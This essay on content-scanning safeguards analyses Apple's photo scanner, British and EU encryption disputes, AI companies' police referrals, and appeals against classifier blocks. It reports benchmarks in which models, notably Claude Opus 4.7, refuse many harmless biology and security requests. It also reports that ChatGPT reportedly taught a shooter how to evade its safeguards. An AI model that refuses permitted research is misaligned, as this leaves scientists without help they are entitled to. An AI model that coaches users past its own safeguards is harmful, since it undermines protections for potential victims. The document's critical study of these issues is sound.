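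In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the government a copy of every chip's key. To prevent abuse, the administration planned to split each key between two agencies, so that neither could listen in alone. But both agencies answered to the same president. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

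In 2016 the FBI got a court order telling Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it wanted to open only that phone. Apple replied that the software would work on other iPhones and that more requests would follow. Manhattan's district attorney already had about 175 locked Apple devices. The FBI dropped the case when an outside contractor unlocked the phone, so no higher court decided whether a judge could make a company build such a tool.

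### How Apple's photo scanner would have worked

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known child abuse images among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. It tried to build limits into the software itself, so that users would not have to trust Apple or any single government. Apple (2021) set out the design in a security review of its child safety features:

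1. Child safety organisations make hashes of the abuse images they hold. Apple may not possess such images, so it cannot make or check the hashes itself.
2. Apple keeps a hash only if at least two organisations in separate jurisdictions, not controlled by the same government, have supplied it. It discards all the others.
3. Apple encrypts the resulting list and builds it into the operating system, which is the same for every user in the world.
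4. When a user uploads a photo, the phone compares the photo's hash with the list. The encryption hides the result even from the phone, which seals it in a "safety voucher" and uploads it with the photo.
5. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches. Below that, Apple cannot even count the matches, because the phone mixes in fake vouchers.
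6. Above the threshold, Apple sees a low-resolution copy of each matching photo. A different kind of hash checks the copies, and then a person looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation, which works with the police.

The hashing system, NeuralHash, recognises a known picture even after someone has cropped or resized it.

Apple set the threshold at 30 matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. When it compared 100 million innocent photos with the American hash list, it got three false matches. It then assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times worse, though Apple described the difference as two orders of magnitude. At that rate, if errors are independent, a library would need about six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one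 in a trillion. Errors in a burst of nearly identical photos would not be independent, which is one reason to have a person check the result.

Few AI safeguards have comparable evidence behind them. Anthropic's published test of its nuclear classifier seems to have included only about 81 harmless prompts.

### Could the safeguards survive a government order?

Two months after Apple's announcement, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued against any use of client-side scanning, which checks content on a user's own device before it is encrypted or uploaded. The group behind the paper included some of the inventors of modern cryptography. Supporters present client-side scanning as a compromise, since messages stay encrypted and little leaves the device unless the software finds something. The paper argues that it is effectively bulk interception, spread across everyone's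 devices, and that criminals can evade it while hackers gain a new target. It also warns that only a policy decision would stop a government from adding other material to the list of what the software looks for, and that a software update could extend the search from uploaded photos to everything on the phone.

If a government ordered Apple to find people who had a banned protest poster, each of Apple's safeguards would prevent something, but the government could get around every one.

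| Safeguard | What it would prevent | How the government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-jurisdiction rule | Adding the poster through a charity in one country | Get an ally to list the poster too, or order Apple to drop the rule |
| One list for all users, with a published fingerprint | Giving dissidents a special list | Change the list for everyone, at the same time as a routine update |
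| Threshold of 30 matches | Finding someone who has a single poster | Add many of the movement's images, or order a lower threshold |
| Human review | Reports about anything except child abuse | Order the reviewers to report posters |
| Scanning only uploads to iCloud | Searching photos that stay on the phone | Order a software update |

The design is strong against secret tampering by outsiders. As Apple points out, secretly adding a poster to the list would achieve nothing unless somebody also told Apple's reviewers to look for it and forced them to report it. Auditors could confirm that the list contained only hashes from both organisations. The design is much weaker against an order to Apple, because Apple wrote the software and employed the reviewers. Apple promised to refuse any request to add other images, but a country could make refusal illegal.

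In 2016, Apple could object that the FBI was asking it to create a tool that did not exist. It could not have made that objection with the scanner already on every phone. This holds even though, as a defender of the plan could point out, a government with this much power over Apple could order it to build a scanner from nothing.

Researchers also found a technical weakness within weeks. They extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones and produced different pictures with the same hash, so an attacker might have been able to fill a victim's account with innocent-looking pictures that registered as matches. Apple had planned its other hash for this situation. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that this second hash would run on servers instead of phones, which makes it harder to attack and easier to replace.

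Apple postponed its photo-scanning plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, one of its privacy executives explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that wanted scanning. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves. He also wrote that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, the objection that Apple's safeguards had been meant to answer.

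### The case for scanning

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, thought the critics had given up too early. In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), they wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. Child abuse online takes different forms, such as sharing known images or grooming a child in conversation, and they wanted to assess a separate solution for each. They insisted that "*details matter*" and that discussing the subject in generalities would almost certainly lead to the wrong outcome.

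To limit scope creep, they suggested that several child protection groups could control the list of images, so that no government could add to it alone. This is close to Apple's rule and has the same limits. It addresses the concern that one state might corrupt the list, but does less to protect against a state ordering the company to use a different list.

Their case is stronger on the harm that scanning could prevent. If a service encrypts everything and scans nothing, the company cannot report images of child abuse that it would otherwise have found, and the children in them bear the consequences. Abelson and colleagues doubted that scanning would help investigators much, because offenders could evade it. Careful offenders may do so, but many people who share these images are not careful, which is why companies find so many of them on unencrypted services.

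### Britain's secret notices to Apple

On the day it abandoned photo scanning, Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices. When the option is turned on, Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a warrant. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice aimed at this feature. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group, describes such notices as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the state can use its investigatory powers.

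Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025, so new users there cannot turn it on. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), people who already had it will have to turn it off to keep using their accounts, but Apple had set no deadline by 19 November 2026. The withdrawal makes British data less secure without Apple having to build a new way in, because Apple holds the keys when the feature is off, and someone could steal them.

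American politicians objected, and President Trump likened the demand to something one hears about China. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another that covered only British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, then dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The one limit on the demand so far therefore seems to have come from diplomacy, and it protects only people outside Britain. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple has gone back to the tribunal to challenge the narrower demand. Privacy International had continued its own case.

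For almost two years, ministers refused to confirm that the government had given Apple a notice, arguing that confirmation would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected this argument and confirmed that the notice existed. Newspapers had already reported it from government sources, and the judges inferred that the government had authorised those briefings. The notice's contents are still secret. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the law allows ministers to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than it needs to.

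The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the online world should be no different. A spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators, and that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a fair objection to leaving public safety to Apple, but voters can hardly hold ministers responsible for an order that ministers will not admit making. Levy and Robinson themselves argued in 2018 that the details of any access scheme would probably become public anyway.

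### Europe's argument over what to scan for

The European Union has argued publicly for more than four years about how far scanning should go. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call "chat control", included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, also dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) feared that the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

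A temporary EU regulation adopted in July 2026 lets services scan private messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

The permanent rules are still in dispute. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) sets out the positions in a leaked German diplomatic cable from November:

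| Question | Member states | Parliament's negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages? | Any user's, if the company chooses to scan | Specific users' |
| What material? | At least nine states want known images, new images and grooming; others want less | Known images only |
| Who decides? | The company | A judge |

Hash matching can find only images that have already been identified. Detecting new images or grooming would require a classifier, which makes false positives and false negatives more likely. By limiting detection to known material, Parliament would therefore restrict which technology could be used as well as what it could look for.

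Parliament would also accept orders that oblige a company to search, provided they target suspects. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that after the September round, the Irish government, which has chaired the Council's talks since July, had no mandate to agree to such orders for private messages. The government said that some states might accept weaker limits on voluntary scanning, such as search plans and reviews afterwards, as long as these did not delay the scanning.

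By late November all sides had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a leak published on 1 December showed that Ireland had proposed dropping the explicit protection for them from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could open the way to client-side scanning. Negotiators were also discussing a package that would combine voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called it "ridiculous" to offer mass surveillance plus additional measures as a compromise between the two.

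EU member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next negotiation with Parliament is due on 8 December. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation wants a deal "without delay" and says children's safety is at risk. Nearly 600 scientists have asked the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue until 2028.

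### A two-jurisdiction rule for classifiers

AI companies normally process chats on their own servers, where their software has to read a question to answer it. A classifier there breaks no encryption, so many of the security objections to Apple's scanner do not apply. But this access also removes a protection, because an AI company cannot tell a government that it lacks the key, as Apple can for an account with Advanced Data Protection. The AI company has the conversation and often a working classifier as well. Users would also find it harder to notice a secret order. British customers could see that Apple had withdrawn a feature, but users would see no change if a nuclear classifier silently flagged one more kind of question.

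The two-jurisdiction rule does not depend on encryption, so an AI company could adopt it. For a nuclear classifier, the NNSA might work with France's atomic energy commission, which designs that country's warheads. Apple's software could find the overlap between two charities' lists because the same picture would produce the same hash on both. Two agencies would describe the same warning sign in different words, so their lists could not be matched this way. The agencies could instead label the same set of synthetic requests, without seeing each other's answers, and the company could train the classifier to flag only the kinds of requests that both labeled concerning. The labels below are invented.

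| Request | American label | French label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request for help with a weapon design | concerning | concerning | flagged |
| Homework on reactor fuel | harmless | harmless | allowed |
| Question about accidents at American weapons laboratories | concerning | harmless | allowed |
| Innocent-looking question that only American tests have shown to be dangerous | concerning | harmless | allowed |

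In the third row, the rule prevents scope creep because France has no reason to protect American laboratories from embarrassment. In the last row, the rule misses a dangerous question. Apple's rule had the same drawback, because it discarded every image that only one country's organisations knew about. A single missed request could matter more with nuclear weapons, and secrecy law might stop the NNSA from explaining to the French why the question is dangerous.

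The rule would work well against a category that serves only one government's interests. China, for example, would struggle to find another government to support its ban on harming the national image, unless the two agreed to protect each other's reputations. The rule would do little against categories that many governments want, such as leaked official documents. Apple required only that the organisations be under different governments, so close allies could approve each other's requests. Even a widely agreed list can be unbalanced, as was the UN sanctions list behind the shared database of terrorist content.

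A classifier generalises from its examples, so it may flag requests that neither agency labelled. The company could also lower the threshold for flagging without asking either agency. Both agencies would need to test the finished filter on new requests, and test it again whenever the company retrained it.

The rule also would not bind a government that can shut the product down. When the United States took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, a French objection to the new hacking classifier would not have brought the model back. Waiting for a second country could leave a dangerous jailbreak open for weeks. A company could let one government add an emergency rule that expires after, say, 30 days unless a body in another jurisdiction confirms it. The first government could still threaten the company to keep the emergency rule in place, but it would have to make a new demand after another country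 had declined to confirm the rule.

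## When do flagged conversations reach the police?

An AI company can read the chats on its servers, so a filter it built to refuse requests can also produce reports about the people who send them. A report can lead to an arrest, which is more serious for the user than being refused an answer.

### From a hit to a report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps in between:

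1. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, flag a conversation or an account.
2. Trained staff read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time.
3. They dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A banned user can appeal.
4. Investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.
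5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Software can block a request just by scoring its text. To report someone, the company also has to keep the text, link it to an account, work out which police force to tell, and have people read what the software flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

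US law requires a company that finds child abuse images on its service to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Companies can usually choose whether to report threats of violence. Federal law lets communications providers disclose messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as such a provider.

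The table compares three companies. The retention periods, and all of Google's entries, reflect privacy notices and policies as they stood in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Staff read flagged conversations in context | A safeguards team enforces the rules, with few public details of its review | Reviewers read some chats, after Google separates them from the user's account |
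| Retention | Deleted chats go within 30 days, unless OpenAI needs them for security or legal reasons | Up to two years for flagged chats and seven for their scores | Up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Test for telling the police | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Broad permission to disclose data for safety | Reasonable belief that disclosure can prevent death or serious physical harm |
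| Count of its own referrals for violence | Over 200 in July–September 2026 | None in its transparency hub | Apparently none |

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate for all bans could be much lower. But a wrongly banned user at least knows about the ban, while someone a company reports to the police may not find out until officers arrive.

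OpenAI's rules are stricter when the police ask first. Under OpenAI's (2026) US data request policy, officers need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of a chat. In an emergency they can ask without one if they explain why there is no time to get it. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It also promises to tell users about a government demand before it complies, except in emergencies or when the law forbids telling them. This promise doesn't cover referrals that OpenAI starts itself.

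Those referrals may now be the more common route. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, an average of 73 a quarter, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. It made over 200 referrals in the next quarter. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and the number of requests is growing quickly, from 71 of all kinds in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026.

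### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that police found the shooter dead inside the school.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. Its abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the activity did not meet its threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent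 planning".

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity. According to the report, some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

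After the ban, the shooter used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed this account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

Four federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. At the ministers' request, OpenAI agreed to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. It also promised to work with the government on its referral criteria, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

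OpenAI had already changed its most important rule, the criteria for referring a user to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining them with outside experts "several months ago". It no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before making a referral. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. If the company adopted them before 10 February, as her wording suggests, it could have found the account by applying them to those it had recently closed, but there is no sign that it did.

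Canada got these promises without passing a law. Of the six decisions in a classifier policy, its ministers influenced who sees flagged data and perhaps how cautious the detection threshold is. The result is a public letter, unlike Britain's secret notice to Apple, so anyone can compare it with what OpenAI does later.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). In September, British Columbia sued the company in California over its failure to warn them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). That month, an American journalist revealed some of the shooter's conversations and reportedly learned that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious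 questions' about OpenAI*, 2026). If so, the chatbot's refusals failed as well as OpenAI's process for referring conversations to the police.

Federal Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases involving violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, and later asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code too (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*,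 2026).

### Should companies report users earlier?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the strongest argument for earlier referral. A report in June 2025 would have given the police almost eight months to look into the shooter, though nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to act.

A referral to the police can lead to an arrest, as a Florida case shows. In March 2026 a financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded places she often visited and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted local investigators, and they arrested him. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he had not owned any guns.

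A Brazilian case is harder to judge. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer who wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and dying himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June because they believed he planned to kill the boy by the next day. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his home.

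The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him because the investigation had been slow. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, though he had to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from his son. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Experts in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stress the need to analyse complete conversations. The police may have saved a child's life or jailed a man for fantasies. Reviewers often cannot tell such cases apart, so a referral policy has to work for both.

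Lowering the threshold for referral would catch more attackers, but each additional attacker caught would mean referring more and more people who plan no violence. As an invented example, suppose reviewers receive 10,000 flagged conversations, of which 100 come from people who plan violence.

| Referral rule | Planners reported | Planners missed | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
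|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 90% of planners and 2% of the rest | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| Looser: refers 98% of planners and 10% of the rest | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |

Under the looser rule, the police receive reports on eight more people who were planning attacks and 792 more who weren't planning anything. Preventing eight attacks might justify 792 brief, careful enquiries, but would hardly justify 792 arrests. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which the company does not control. Extra reports also take up officers' time, so a genuine warning could get less attention.

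OpenAI has not published the figures needed to estimate its own rates. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not break down its total number of referrals by country or say how many led to charges. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, the company linked to two news stories, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including these figures.

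Evidence that reporting deters users is indirect, because nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI chats. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the public learned in June 2013 of the National Security Agency's mass surveillance. Most of those readers presumably had innocent reasons to look. People with violent or suicidal thoughts may be similarly reluctant to confide in a chatbot that might report them, and would then miss any advice to seek help.

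Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will also have ChatGPT give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and let it end chats that show a fixation on violence. The limit on detail is meant for potential imitators, but it will also apply to historians who study such attacks.

### When does a company search for the government?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution usually requires the government to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents examine a parcel that Federal Express employees had already opened. Police can look at what a private party found, but they generally need a warrant to go much further.

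In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's automated filter flagged an email because the hash of one attached image matched that of a known child abuse image. AOL sent the email and its four attachments to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened them. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, the court held that NCMEC counted as part of the government because Congress had given it special duties and powers, and that it had gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email.

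In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software used file hashes to match four of Wilson's attachments to images that Google employees had previously classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments, but an investigator did, without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled the search unlawful because the investigator learned more than Google had. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to open files flagged this way, partly because hash matches are so reliable.

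These cases make human review of chats legally important. If an OpenAI employee reads a threat and sends it to the FBI, agents who read the same passage probably aren't extending the company's search. If software automatically sent the police a user's whole history because of a high classifier score, officers might need a warrant to read it. The score is also weaker evidence than a hash match because it is only an estimate.

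Human review does not help if the company was acting as the government's agent from the start. Courts typically ask how far officials encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the private party meant to help the police or had its own reasons. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated some drug tests by private railways as government searches even though the rules permitted the tests without requiring them. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them done and wanted to have access to the results. Courts have usually not treated internet companies as government agents, because the companies have business reasons to keep child abuse images off their services.

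No court appears to have decided whether a classifier built from a state's list of indicators changes the answer. Reasoning from the existing cases suggests that the list alone would matter less than the pressure to use it and what happens to the results:

| Arrangement | Is the company likely to be the government's agent? |
|---|---|
| It writes its own policy and occasionally reports a threat | Probably not, since it has its own reasons to search |
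| It chooses to use an agency's list and keeps the results | Probably not, though the agency has helped to define the search |
| It uses the list and has agreed to report every hit to the agency | Uncertain, and closer to *Skinner* |
| It does so because officials threatened to take its product off the market | Quite possibly |
| A law requires it to scan chats and report hits | Very probably |

Anthropic's nuclear classifier seems to belong in the second row, because the company adopted it voluntarily and the NNSA worked only with synthetic prompts during development. The hacking classifier for Fable 5 is closer to the fourth row, because Anthropic built it under export controls and then promised to report malicious activity. A defendant flagged by the hacking classifier would have a better argument than one flagged by the nuclear classifier, even though officials are known to have supplied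 a list only for the nuclear one. The government could reply that Anthropic already had cybersecurity classifiers and its own reasons to stop hackers.

A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study led by Shelby Grossman found that NCMEC hesitates to tell platforms what to look for, because doing so might make the platforms government agents. The NNSA gave Anthropic that kind of guidance. This guidance matters little while the classifier only helps Anthropic enforce its own rules, but it could matter a great deal if prosecutors used a flagged chat as evidence.

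Prosecutors could also argue that the Constitution doesn't protect the privacy of text that users voluntarily give an AI company. An appeals court rejected a similar argument about email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), but no federal appeals court appears to have settled the question for chatbots.

Even a user who wins these arguments may gain little. The usual remedy is to exclude the evidence from trial, which does not help someone whom police question but never charge. Ackerman won in 2016, but in 2020 the same appeals court let prosecutors use the evidence because investigators had acted in good faith. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States, so it would not have protected the Brazilian farmer from OpenAI's report to the FBI.

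## How can a category be challenged?

Most people affected by a classifier get a refusal or a weaker answer and never go to court. They can contest either the individual decision or the category itself. For example, a virologist refused help with a vaccine strain could argue that the classifier misread her question, or that virologists should be allowed to ask such questions. Nearly all existing procedures deal only with individual decisions.

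### A blocked user

In September 2026 two researchers asked several models about a laboratory method that removes human DNA from patient samples so that an infecting microbe's DNA is easier to find. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open models all answered. One prompt can't show how often such refusals happen, but this complaint is typical.

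Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers a form for banned users, a review for organisations whose accounts are on hold, and an email address for people who think a warning was a mistake. It lists no way to appeal a single blocked request. OpenAI also accepts appeals against bans. If a classifier only flags conversations, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier appears to, users get no notice and so have nothing to appeal.

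Appeals against Anthropic's bans succeed more often than they used to. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists about 1,000 reversals from 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, or 3%. A year later, 11% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or it may have made more of them, since it banned over 16 times as many accounts as in the earlier period.

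### Asking for an exemption

A professional who keeps getting blocked can apply to a trusted-access programme, which loosens the safeguards for people the company has vetted. Explaining their role to the model may not help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a contest in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements from the same prompts, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a sign of an attack. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

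Individuals can join Anthropic's security programme only at its lowest level, Defense Access, and only on a paid plan. They must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Members normally must let Anthropic retain their data.

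Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, so a competent security team could be rejected because of the country it works in. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme page describes no appeal to anyone else. In an email that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) offers approved members a form for reporting false positives and promises to review the specific block.

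According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI was expanding its security programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on defensive work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes further levels of access for people willing to prove more about themselves.

Biologists face a higher barrier. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which leaves out independent scientists and students whose universities have not applied. An organisation's research must fit its institutional mission, it must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end its access "in its sole discretion". OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers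 with beneficial aims.

Anthropic worked with the US government on access for biologists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company had enrolled the first participants, while other biologists and chemists could still use only its Opus models. The company has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with looser biology safeguards. Officials who helped to set a category could therefore also influence who is exempt from it.

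Exemptions are useful because a verified hospital laboratory is less risky than an anonymous account, but they leave the rule in place for everyone else. They may also reduce the pressure to change the rule, because the large laboratories and security firms best able to argue with the company no longer need to.

### What outside researchers have measured

Outside researchers can show that a rule blocks too much. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of protein design work but have different targets. The first target is an ordinary human protein, the second is a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third is a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The researchers ran every prompt five times on 19 models.

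Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts about ordinary human proteins, up from 33.3% for the previous version of Opus. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and thirteen of the models refused 6% or fewer. Both versions of Opus refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so the stricter version brought no gain that this test could detect. It may still have resisted jailbreaks better, which the main test did not measure.

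The riskiest group of requests is also a doubtful standard for what a model should refuse. In one example, the user asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be a step toward a treatment, so a doctor might want the answer, but a model that refuses gets credit for recognising danger.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested models on 144 questions that they think any model should answer, and their results were very different from those in *RefusalBench*. Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the questions and GPT-5.5 no more than about 2%. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from the questions. *RefusalBench* consists of specialised protein design work, whereas *BioTIER*'s set covers general biology and basic questions about risky subjects. Opus 4.7's refusals were mostly on the basic questions about risky subjects,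 which are near the boundary. A company could truthfully cite the low figure while its critics cite the high one, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden danger. Depending on the model and the software around it, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Systems that refused more of one group also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the filters reacted to wording more than to danger. For example, a request to design proteins that bind cobra toxin contains an alarming word even though it resembles antivenom research, while a request to produce the protein in an attached file contains none, even if the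 file describes a toxin.

Most of those refusals came from the companies' separate filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%, so OpenAI could remove most of these refusals without retraining the model. Some of the researchers work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and has a commercial reason to want fewer refusals. The researchers kept all but two tasks private for safety reasons, so others can't easily check whether the routine ones were as harmless as they seem.

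### Testing a rule nobody can read

Comparing closely matched prompts can reveal part of a hidden policy. In Weidener and colleagues' middle group, the four Anthropic models refused every protein design prompt but only 35% of the prompts that asked for code to analyse data. The researchers inferred that Anthropic distinguishes between designing a microbe's proteins and writing software about them. A critic could then challenge the category by arguing about where that line should be.

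Repeating a test can reveal unannounced changes. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks. On questions they think models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's fell by 15. Detecting smaller changes requires larger samples. A tester who asks new questions every month needs about 430 each time for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 5% to 10%. Reusing the same questions usually requires fewer.

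Some facts remain out of reach however many questions a researcher asks.

| What the researcher wants to know | Access needed | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Whether harmless questions are refused more often than before | An account and a fixed set of questions | Anyone, at the risk of a ban |
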